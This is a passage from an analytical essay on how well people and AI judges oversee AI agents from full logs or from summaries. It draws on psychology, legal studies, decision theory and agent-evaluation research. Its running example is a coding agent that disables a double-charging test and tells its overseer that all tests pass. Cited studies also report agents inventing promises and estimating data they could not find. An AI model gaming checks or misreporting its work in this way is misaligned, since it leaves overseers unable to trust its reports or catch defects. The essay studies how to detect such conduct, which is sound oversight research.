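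Psychologists have developed better methods, in which the interviewer tries to make liars and honest people respond differently. In one, the Strategic Use of Evidence, the interviewer withholds some of the evidence until the suspect has given an account. An honest person's account will usually fit the withheld evidence, while a liar's may contradict it. In the Dutch murder case, X gave his account after reading the case file, so if he was lying, he could have fitted his story to the evidence.

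Hartwig and Bond report that strategic interviews typically increase the differences between liars and honest people. Bogaard and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which training in the Strategic Use of Evidence improved the accuracy of American law enforcement officers. They explain that such methods draw out more detail and make it possible to check a statement against independent evidence.

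So questioning can raise accuracy, but mainly because of what the person says in reply. Someone who later read the transcript alongside the evidence could notice the same contradictions. The live interviewer's advantage is being able to choose the next question.

It is less clear how much these techniques help in court. Denault and Patterson note that psychologists designed them for investigators, whereas judges and jurors in adversarial trials mostly listen while lawyers ask the questions. Leggatt believes cross-examination can sometimes expose a lie, but he left that subject out of his lecture for lack of time.

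The developer at the online shop could question the agent strategically by not mentioning step 212 until after asking whether it had changed any tests. If the agent said no, the developer could disprove the answer from the log and would have good reason to distrust the rest of the closing message. A developer with only the closing message could ask the same question but could not check the answer.

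## Whether direct observation improves other judgements

Most of an overseer's decisions about an AI agent have little to do with whether it is lying. The developer at the online shop needs to find out whether the shop still charges some customers twice, and perhaps to predict whether the same agent would do the next job well. Psychologists have studied whether people make such factual judgements and predictions better when they see more of the evidence, or see it first-hand, and they know most about interviews.

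### When an interview makes predictions worse

In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of the impressions they made in interviews. Through their training and the year after it, they did about as well as the students the school had preferred. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, cite this episode as a sign that such interviews are nearly worthless, and then test whether an interview can do harm.

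In their first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. Before the prediction, the researchers gave them the student's earlier grade average and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most also made a prediction for a second student they had not met, using only background information. Predictions made without an interview had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual grades, compared with 0.31 for those made after an interview. The earlier average alone had a correlation of 0.65, so the interviewers would have done better to use it as their prediction.

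Psychologists call this dilution: people who receive weak information alongside strong information rely less on the strong. A little algebra shows how much damage it can do. Let G be the earlier average and N the impression from the interview, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that N is unrelated both to G and to the grade. A prediction of the form G + kN then has a correlation with the grade of

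r = ρ / √(1 + k²),

where ρ is the correlation for G alone. Someone who gives the impression as much weight as the earlier average (k = 1) drops from 0.65 to 0.46. The factor 1/√(1 + k²) is also the correlation between the predictions and the earlier average, which in the experiment was roughly 0.58. If the rest of each prediction had been pure noise, the correlation with actual grades would have been about 0.65 × 0.58, or 0.38. It was in fact slightly lower, so the interviewers apparently learned nothing useful from 20 minutes of conversation.

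The interviewers thought they had learned something useful, even when the answers had nothing to do with the truth. In one group, the student being interviewed began after the halfway break to answer every question by a secret rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. The interviews went on much as before. Asked on a four-point scale whether they had obtained valuable information, these interviewers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.00 among those who got honest answers to similar questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, the habit of fitting whatever one hears into a coherent story. They mention a hiring panel that admired how composed a candidate was after turning up 25 minutes late, when in fact she had the wrong time and thought she was early.

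The harm did not appear in a second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with actual grades after a recording and 0.26 without one. Watching may still be no safer than conducting an interview, because earlier grades predicted actual grades much less well in this experiment (0.37), which left less accuracy for the interviews to reduce. The two experiments also used only seven and eight sets of grades, so the difference between them may be due to which students the researchers happened to recruit.

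Structured interviews, in which the interviewer plans the questions in advance and asks every candidate the same ones, predict job performance "somewhat better" than unstructured interviews, according to Dana and colleagues, who cite several reviews. Bonaccio and Powell (2020), in *Novice Interviewees’ Faulty Beliefs about Interview Structure*, note that managers and candidates still prefer unstructured ones. Since the interviewer meets the candidate either way, the improvement must come from the structure. An overseer could likewise write down what to look for before opening the log, for example whether the agent changed any tests and whether it changed them back.

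Some people defend open-ended interviews because they might reveal something nobody thought to ask about. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such a fact a "broken leg", since it overrides the usual predictors. Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can tell real broken legs from false alarms, but they accept that spotting a few could in theory justify some extra mistakes on ordinary cases. The argument is much stronger for an agent's trajectory, because the log contains the broken leg: at step 212, the agent switched off the check for double charging. Nothing a student said in those interviews could have settled the semester's grades. The experiment is therefore a reason not to add unstructured conversation to good evidence, but it is a poor reason to keep an overseer from reading the log.

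### One film and many verdicts

A recording of an event ought to be better evidence than an impression of a person. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a recording as conclusive. Police in Georgia had clocked a driver, Harris, at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and he refused to stop. After a chase of about seven minutes, an officer, Timothy Scott, rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down, and he sued. The lower courts wanted a jury to decide. They read the evidence as showing that Harris had stayed in control, slowed for turns and usually signalled.

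Eight of the nine justices concluded otherwise after watching the film from the police cars. They saw the driver run red lights and force other drivers onto the shoulder, and held that no reasonable jury could find for him. The Court put the film on its website and said it was "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself". Justice Stevens, the ninth, watched the same film and thought it confirmed what the lower courts had said.

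Researchers showed about six minutes of the film to some 1,350 American adults, along with a list of facts that both sides accepted. About three-quarters agreed with the Court that the danger justified ramming the car, and a similar share thought Harris more to blame than the police. But 45% thought the chase had not been worth the risk to the public. Black viewers, Democrats and people with egalitarian views were all more sympathetic to Harris. Elderly viewers saw as much danger in the driving as younger ones did, although Stevens had suggested that his colleagues saw it as dangerous because they were too young to have learned to overtake on two-lane roads.

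Unlike a jury, these viewers had not heard lawyers argue or discussed the film with one another. No group read a written account of the chase, so the results can't show whether the film divided people more or less than a description would have. They do undermine the Court's confidence that anyone who watched would agree. The viewers agreed more about how dangerous the driving was than about whether the police should have given chase, which depends on values that the film can't show. Two developers reading the edit at step 212 would likewise agree on which lines changed, but they might disagree about whether the agent was cheating or had forgotten to undo a debugging step.

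People's beliefs about what they are watching can also matter. In *They Saw a Protest*, a follow-up study, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed people a video of a demonstration. They told half of them that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic and the other half that the protest was against the US military's policy on gay service members. Viewers with similar values disagreed about what the protesters had physically done when they had been told different causes. A label such as "routine debugging" at the top of a log could have a similar effect on a reader.

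Even the choice of copy can change the evidence. The film on the Court's website and the version in the trial record both covered every second of the chase, but the website's copy was in black and white and the trial copy was in colour. In black and white, a viewer can't tell a red traffic light from a green one or pick out brake lights, and much of the screen is a blur of flashing spots. The colour version shows that some of those spots are street signs and the headlights of cars that have pulled over.

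### Slow motion and camera angle

Playback speed can also affect judgement, even though it leaves the content of a recording complete. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion thought the action more intentional, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had passed. The odds that a jury would unanimously convict the killer of first-degree murder were four times as high if the jurors had seen only slow motion, according to the account in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018).

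Showing viewers both regular speed and slow motion reduced the bias but did not remove it in four further experiments with 2,737 people, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016).

Later studies of whether experts make the same mistake had mixed results. Spitz and colleagues had 88 elite football referees from five European countries judge 60 real tackles, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Slow motion barely affected how often they agreed with an expert panel (63% against 61%, p = .11), but it made them harsher. Its coefficient in the statistical model was 0.90, so it multiplied the odds of a more severe sanction by about 2.5 (e^0.90). For a typical referee judging a typical yellow-card tackle, the estimated chance of a red card was about 6% at normal speed and 13% in slow motion.

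Referees can become harsher without becoming less accurate, because a stricter standard corrects some decisions that were too lenient and makes others too severe. This change matters a great deal to a player who is sent off, but an overseer who checked only an accuracy score would miss it.

Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found that slow motion did not generally bias judgements of intent. They tested 80 of the 100 officials who run matches in England's top two divisions. Each official judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues and saw every incident twice, either at the same speed or once at each speed. They called 53.8% of the incidents deliberate after two slow-motion viewings and 56.3% after two at normal speed, a difference that could be due to chance. Slow motion sharpened the officials'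 distinctions between offences, making red-card offences look worse and yellow-card offences milder. The order of the two speeds made hardly any difference, except that contact looked somewhat heavier when slow motion came first.

One of the two researchers works for the body that manages these referees, which has an interest in showing that video review is safe. Their criticism of the original work is fair, though, because its only sporting evidence on intent came from laypeople who watched a single tackle online. But in their own study every clip lasted six seconds, so the normal-speed clips showed more of the build-up to each tackle, and the officials may have been responding to that extra context as well as to the speed. It seems safest to conclude that slow motion can make an act look more deliberate, especially to laypeople, but doesn't do so reliably for trained officials.

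Slow motion helps with some questions. Spitz and colleagues cite experiments in which it helped officials judge more accurately whether a player was offside and whether a foul had occurred in a crowded penalty area. Under the football rules that Mather and Breivik quote, video referees should likewise use slow motion for matters such as where contact took place, and normal speed for how forceful it was.

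Camera position can similarly bias judgements in criminal cases. Havener (2014), in *Effects of Videoconferencing on Perception in the Courtroom*, describes a 1986 experiment in which Lassiter and Irvine filmed one mock interrogation from three angles. Viewers thought the police had applied the least pressure when the camera faced the suspect and the most when it faced the detective. In later studies, neither a warning about the bias nor a period of discussion removed it. Filming both people equally from the side was the most neutral arrangement. Changing a slanted presentation may therefore help an AI overseer more than warning about it.

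### Hearings by video

Courts now hold enough hearings by video for researchers to compare outcomes across thousands of real cases. US immigration judges held nearly 6 million hearings in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, about 2.2 million of them remotely, according to *Immigration Courts* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. For people in detention, 73% of hearings were remote.

The best-known evidence that video leads to harsher decisions comes from Cook County, Illinois, which moved most of its bail hearings to closed-circuit television in 1999. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues (2010) found that judges set markedly higher bail after the change, but not for the serious charges they continued to hear in person, so it is less likely that the rise happened because judges were becoming harsher overall. *The Impact of Video Proceedings on Fairness and Access to Justice* (Bannon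 and Adelstein, 2020) includes this study in its review of research on remote hearings.

It doesn't show whether the earlier, lower bail amounts were too low, too high or about right. Bail is meant to ensure that defendants come back to court, but a judge who sets it higher than a defendant can pay never finds out whether that person would have returned.

Immigration judges did not become harsher in the same way. In *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, Eagly (2015) analysed government records for a national sample of nearly 154,000 cases that ended in 2011 or 2012, all involving adults who were detained throughout. People who appeared by video were more likely to end up deported. But after she controlled for the judge, nationality, type of charge, legal representation and year, judges granted applications at statistically indistinguishable rates by video and in person. The difference arose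 earlier in the process, when detainees who appeared in person were 90% more likely to apply to stay and 35% more likely to find a lawyer.

Eagly suggests that many detainees found a televised hearing illegitimate or hard to follow. A representative of the immigration judges told her that detainees see the judge as "a big, disembodied head on the television". If Eagly is right, video mainly affected the detainees rather than the judge.

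The equal grant rates are weaker evidence of equal judging than they seem, because video may change who applies. Suppose 100 detainees apply in person and judges grant 40 applications. On video, 40 of the 100 never apply, all of them with hopeless cases. The remaining 60 include all 40 who deserve to win, so equally fair judges would grant two-thirds of the applications. If they granted only 40%, the rates would match even though 16 people with good claims lost. If video instead mostly discouraged people with strong claims but no lawyer, equal rates could hide more lenient judging on video.

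Participation doesn't always fall when hearings go remote. In housing cases, the National Housing Law Project (NHLP, 2025), which advocates for tenants, links remote hearings to lower default rates, meaning fewer people lose their cases by failing to appear. Remote hearings save a tenant with a job and a phone a trip to court, but a detainee on camera loses contact with the courtroom, so neither result shows the general effect of video.

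None of these court records shows whether judges decided correctly. A decision to grant asylum is right if the applicant would have faced persecution at home, and no database records whether the people allowed to stay would have. GAO instead interviewed officials, judges and lawyers, who generally thought that the benefits of remote hearings outweighed the problems. Their satisfaction can help in planning a court system, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because the students in the grade experiment were also pleased with interviews that had made their predictions worse.

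### What applies to a full log and what applies only to live viewing

The research on remote hearings is relevant only to the choice between watching live and watching from a distance, since the judge can hear all the testimony either way. The same is true of an experiment Havener describes, which compared live and videotaped witnesses. Observers found the live witnesses more eloquent and more pleasant, but were no better at remembering their statements or spotting lies.

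The grade experiments are more relevant to the choice between a full log and a summary, because they varied how much information people received. They support giving an overseer the strongest evidence separately from the rest. At the online shop, the developer should rerun the original payment test before reading the agent's account of its work, and should not let 188 steps of competent tidying outweigh a failure. But a summary made this way must still include any unusual fact that should change the decision, such as the broken leg, and the summary's author may not have recognised that fact.

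The research on slow motion, colour and camera angle applies to both logs and summaries, because someone has to decide how to display them. Software that opens the log at step 212 and highlights the edit in red helps the developer see what the agent changed. The developer also needs to see the failed repairs that came before the edit to judge why the agent made it, much as a referee needs to see a tackle at normal speed to judge intent.

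## How much of a long record a reader can use

An overseer with unlimited time and perfect attention would judge an agent's run at least as well from the full log as from a summary. Real overseers have limited time and attention, so a summary can help them notice the decisive step, but it can also hide that step.

### A reader who misses nothing

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares sources of information by what people can achieve with them. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can achieve any expected loss that is achievable with the second.

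To apply this to an agent's run, let T be the trajectory and S a summary that someone computes from it. Let θ be the fact that matters, such as whether the shop still charges some customers twice, and let u(d, θ) be the payoff from decision d. The best expected payoff for someone who reads the trajectory is

V(T) = E[ max_d E( u(d, θ) | T ) ],

and V(S) has the same form with S in place of T. Whatever the payoffs are,

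V(S) ≤ V(T).

Having the full trajectory can't make a reader's best achievable result worse, because the reader can write the summary, put the trajectory away and decide exactly as someone with only the summary would.

A summary is as valuable as the full trajectory for a particular decision if the best choice given the summary is always a best choice given the trajectory as well. To be as valuable for every possible decision, the summary must leave the reader with the same beliefs about θ as the trajectory would, so that P(θ | S) = P(θ | T). Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a source is at least as informative as anything a person can generate from it, but he proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proves it with no limit on the number of possible outcomes.

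Suppose approving a sound run is worth 1 to the shop, approving a defective one is worth −9, and rejecting any run is worth 0. If 5% of runs are defective and the agent always reports that all tests pass, the developer does best to approve everything, for an average payoff of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. A perfect reader of the logs would approve only the sound runs and average 0.95. If every defect is a disabled check, the developer could also average 0.95 by reading a single line on whether the original check still runs.

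Blackwell's result applies only to summaries made from the trajectory alone. A developer who reruns the original payment test gets new information, which can be more useful than even a perfect reading of the log.

### When attention has a price

Reading takes effort, and people skip what doesn't seem worth it. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) asked whether an adviser who only wants good decisions should therefore withhold any information. In their main example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks according to the squared distance from the right answer. Learning takes the student effort, but the teacher cares only about the marks.

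When studying is neither very easy nor very hard for the student, the teacher gets better marks by making the material less precise, for instance by presenting some of the true and false statements as uncertain. Given the full material, the student would put too much effort into less useful distinctions. Lipnowski and colleagues mention a similar result by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), who found examples in which a judge reduces sentencing errors by excluding evidence from a jury that examines only some of what it receives.

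This argument applies only when there are at least three possible states. With two, there is only one distinction to learn, and the adviser should always reveal everything. The shop either double charges or doesn't, so the model gives no reason to keep the log from the developer.

In the model, however, the effort of paying attention depends on how far the reader's beliefs move, not on how much text they read. A 400-step log and a one-line note that the check is off would take the developer the same effort if both left the developer equally sure. This describes log reading poorly, because most of the effort goes into finding step 212.

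### A reader who may overlook step 212

A cruder model captures the problem better. Let a be the chance that the developer notices the decisive step when reading the full log, r the chance that the summary keeps that step, and b the chance that the developer notices it in a summary that does. The log reveals the problem to the developer with probability a, and the summary with probability rb. The summary therefore catches more when

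rb > a, or equivalently r > a/b.

A perfect reader of the full log has a = 1. Since rb can never exceed 1, a summary can't improve on that reader's chance of catching the problem, in line with Blackwell's result. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.95, the summary does better than the log only when r exceeds about 0.63. With a summariser that keeps the decisive step 90% of the time, the developer catches the problem with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the summariser keeps the step 30% of the time, the probability is 0.285, less than half the 0.6 from reading the log.

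Longer logs favour summaries up to a point. As the number of steps grows, a reader is likely to become worse at spotting a problem in the full log, but need not become worse at spotting one that is included in a one-page summary. However, one page about 4,000 steps has to leave out more than one page about 400, so the summary may also be less likely to include the problem.

All three probabilities also depend on the defect. A summariser will probably mention a crash, which the developer would have noticed in the log anyway, but is more likely to leave out a small edit. So r could average 0.9 and still be much lower for the defects that a reader most needs help finding.

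### What people notice in an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study of 36 people who felt confident while missing silent defects, gives a rough idea of *a*. Each participant had six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a stated requirement in the other two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

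Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more by type of defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

If a were 0.39, a summary with b = 0.95 would do better with an r of just over 0.4. The comparison is loose because these participants inspected a single function and had to work out what was wrong with it. A disabled test is easier to recognise, but the developer has to find it among hundreds of steps.

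Few of the failures came from people not checking at all. Participants did more than run the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but targeted checking produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero.

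When participants had such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases (86%). This is the study's closest measure of b, but it is probably too high for an ordinary reader, since someone who has just built a revealing test is already looking for problems. Even with b = 0.86, r would have to exceed 0.70 to beat a log with a = 0.6.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference must be time spent making the repair, so it doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects.

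Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

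Working developers have similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They report that one of the developers' shortcuts is to treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. That shortcut would fail with the edit at step 212.

### A short record can still go unread

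A permission prompt is about as short as a record can be. It shows the command the agent wants to run, so the decisive fact is always there and r = 1. Yet the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so b can be very low even for a single line of text. The likely reason is repetition, which Anthropic blames for "approval fatigue", since someone who has answered fifty prompts has in effect read a long record.

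A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The planted commands are better evidence. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Many users have chosen not to see some or all permission prompts, so they can't use those prompts to stop a dangerous command. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started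 with the checks off.

### Rejecting good work

An overseer who rejected every run would catch every defect, so the comparison also has to include false alarms. Let p be the share of runs that are defective, L the cost of approving a defective run, and C the cost of rejecting a sound one. Let f_log and f_sum be the chances that the developer rejects a sound run after reading the log or the summary. The summary is the better choice when

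p L (rb − a) > (1 − p) C (f_sum − f_log).

For the better summariser, rb − a = 0.255. If 5% of runs are defective and a missed defect is 20 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the summary remains the better choice unless it raises the false-alarm rate by more than 27 percentage points. If a missed defect is only twice as bad, that margin falls to under 3 points.

Either the full log or the summary could produce more false alarms. A long log contains many steps that look odd but are harmless. But a summary might report that the agent disabled a check and omit that it restored the check ten steps later.

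### Opening the log when the summary raises a doubt

The developer doesn't have to choose one record for every run. A common compromise is to read the summary and open the log only if something seems wrong. Let q be the chance that a summary which omits the decisive step still looks odd enough to make the developer open the log. If opening the log always confirms a problem that the developer has already noticed, the chance of catching the defect becomes

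rb + (1 − r) q a.

The table applies this to 1,000 runs, 50 of them defective. It assumes that a = 0.6, b = 0.95 and q = 0.5, and that the summary of a sound run raises a doubt 10% of the time.

| What the developer reads | Defective runs caught, of 50 | Logs opened, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every log | 30 | 1,000 |
| Summaries only, r = 0.9 | 43 | 0 |
| Summaries only, r = 0.3 | 14 | 0 |
| Summaries, then the log if in doubt, r = 0.9 | 44 | about 140 |
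| Summaries, then the log if in doubt, r = 0.3 | 25 | about 127 |

With the good summariser, opening the log adds little to the number of defects caught and mainly lets the developer clear sound runs that looked suspicious. With the bad summariser, opening the log recovers much of the loss, but the developer still catches fewer defects than by reading everything. Catching as many would require q to reach 0.75, which is unlikely when the summary has left out the main problem and a closing message such as "all tests pass" gives the developer no reason to look further.

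Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people move between a summary and the full record. They ran three studies of an agent that finds information on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised the agent with its ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the supervisors noticed.

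In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three kinds of summary, with the full record beside it. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the list, they took the most time overall and consulted the full record most often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the text. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, an impression that a flowchart makes easy to form. The ranking is tentative because each format came with different questions.

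For the third study, the researchers linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the record. Twelve new participants got 37 of 48 judgements right with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. They spotted wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

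Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were partly responsible. The display also ticked requirements that were wrongly listed as met in the agent's record. Links make it easier to act on a doubt, but a false tick makes the doubt less likely to arise, which lowers q in the model. The participants could also search the web and often did the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. A developer with dozens of runs to approve would have less time to do this.

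### What a random sample can find

The developer can also save time by reading a random sample of steps. If exactly one of a run's N steps is bad and the developer reads n of them, the chance of including the bad one is n/N. A sample of 40 from 400 steps would include step 212 10% of the time, and a 95% chance requires reading 380. Sampling works better for faults that recur. If ten of the 400 steps were bad, a sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 66% of the time.

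Sampling whole runs works much better for a different purpose. If 1% of all runs are bad, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a developer checks a random sample of 300 runs and finds no bad ones, the true rate of bad runs is probably below 1%. That limit is almost the same whether the 300 come from 10,000 runs or a million. Sampling helps the developer decide whether to keep using the agent, but it prevents few bad approvals, as does rereading a random tenth of the runs that a first reader passed.

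The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every bad run in the sample. With a = 0.6, the share of runs the reader would identify as bad falls to 0.6%, and the chance of finding at least one in 300 drops from 95% to 84%. The reader would need about 500 runs to bring it back to 95%. An overseer who misses bad runs will also underestimate how common they are, unless the estimate corrects for a.

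A reviewer can check the items that raised doubts along with some chosen at random. Transect, the timeline software by Pilditch and colleagues, has an optional second round in which another model reviews labels the first judge was unsure or inconsistent about, plus a random selection. The random selection can catch labels that the first judge got wrong with confidence, which a review of only the doubtful labels would miss.

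### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

Some records are too large to review by any of these methods without help from AI. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three researchers examined the records of about 1,200 OpenAI agents after a security incident. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and received roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

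Suppose the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work, to read them all. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would finish less than 0.3% of the text.

The researchers instead gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed other agents. This used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out passages for the researchers to inspect. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so even the condensed record was too long to read closely in the time available.

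Random samples helped METR estimate proportions. To check how complete the collection of transcripts was, METR drew 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in the collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. In a separate sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. That suggests a share of about 30%, but with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

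Reading samples was not enough when the researchers wanted to reconstruct what a particular agent had done. They spot-checked the AI agents' accounts, but many passages made sense only with a great deal of surrounding context, so they had to rely substantially on those accounts. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors it hasn't found, and is less sure of its conclusions than it would be if the incident were small enough for people to read.

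## How AI judges perform with full and with shortened trajectories

METR's three researchers needed AI agents to read most of their transcripts, and anyone who oversees many long runs will need similar help. Researchers have tested whether AI judges do better when they see every step by giving the same models records of different lengths. A judge can't catch a fault that is missing from its record, but several judges did worse when researchers added material that looked relevant.

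### Flagging faults that the record doesn't show

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk where an agent handles refunds. In a correct run, the agent takes six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks that the order is eligible, pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. A program made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the result, so Mohammadi knew where every fault was without human labels.

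Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged. For example, the agent might skip the eligibility check but still refund the right amount and send the customer the same message. Mohammadi gave Qwen2.5, a small model with 14 billion parameters, only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and asked whether the agent had handled the case well. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of the four faults was present.

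The judge detected none of the faults, so those percentages do not show partial success. For each faulty run, it received exactly the same text as for the correct run it was based on, and it gave the same verdict. It flagged many replies whether or not the run was faulty, including those in 33 of the 100 correct runs. Those 33 included 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs where the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. This made faults that can occur only when a refund is due look easier to catch.

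Mohammadi then gave the same model every step and told it to check them one by one. The model flagged all 200 faulty runs of these four types and none of the 100 correct ones.

### Comparing each fault with its correct twin

Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, doesn't separate detection from general suspicion. Mohammadi's alternative, paired discrimination, subtracts the suspicion. Let J(x) be 1 if the judge flags run x and 0 if it doesn't. If fᵢ is a faulty run and cᵢ is the correct run it came from, then over n such pairs

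Δ = (1/n) Σ [ J(fᵢ) − J(cᵢ) ].

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct one. It scores 0 if it flags both runs in every pair, and averages 0 if it flags runs at random.

| Fault | Reply only: share flagged | Reply only: Δ | Every step: share flagged | Every step: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, outcome still correct | 43% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Reply unchanged, wrong refund | 73% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
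| Reply contains an invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Agent stops before finishing | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |

A step-by-step check can miss promises that the agent invented. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, though none of the steps included a cancellation. The judge with the full record found nothing wrong with the steps and passed the run. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. At the online shop, a judge like this might examine every step without comparing the steps with the closing message.

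A judge that barely discriminates between runs can also have high recall. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, for a recall of 99% and a Δ of about −0.01.

Simple agreement has the same weakness. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an AI judge read tool logs and decided whether they supported an agent's answer. It agreed with a rule-based check on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time even if each had accepted answers at random at those rates.

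### The record and the instructions

Mohammadi's two judges received different instructions as well as different information, so a further experiment varied the two separately. A judge that saw only the reply did no better on the hidden faults when told to check each step. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply still reached a Δ of 0.69 on those faults, compared with 1.00 when told to check each step. When told to assess only the reply, it caught every unauthorised or incorrect refund, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

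That experiment also showed that recall can be unstable. When Mohammadi ran it on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%. The judge's input had not changed, and its Δ was still zero.

The perfect score on hidden faults may not last on longer runs. With no false alarms in 100 correct runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. If false alarms arose independently at each of the six steps, a judge with that rate would flag a correct 400-step run with probability

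1 − 0.964^(400/6) ≈ 0.91.

The true rate is probably much lower, but six-step runs can't establish that. Pisupati and colleagues found many incorrect flags on longer, realistic runs. Their strongest judge assessed each step separately, and human annotators agreed with the location of about 88% of its flags and with its reasoning on about 65%. An overseer who trusted its explanations would often look at the right step but be misled about what was wrong with it. These figures don't cover errors the judge missed.

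Agents also make different mistakes from the ones Mohammadi planted. When the 14-billion-parameter model ran the support desk itself 60 times, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged 6 of those 13, and 4 of the 47 runs that the checker passed. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. Subtracting each judge's flag rate on the passed runs from its rate on the faulty runs gives 0.38 for the full record and 0.46 for the reply alone. Thirteen faults are too few to rank the judges, and the checker can't detect two of the six fault types. But an agent that stops too early tends to reveal it in its reply, so a short record can be enough to catch that fault.

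### Judging one action before it happens

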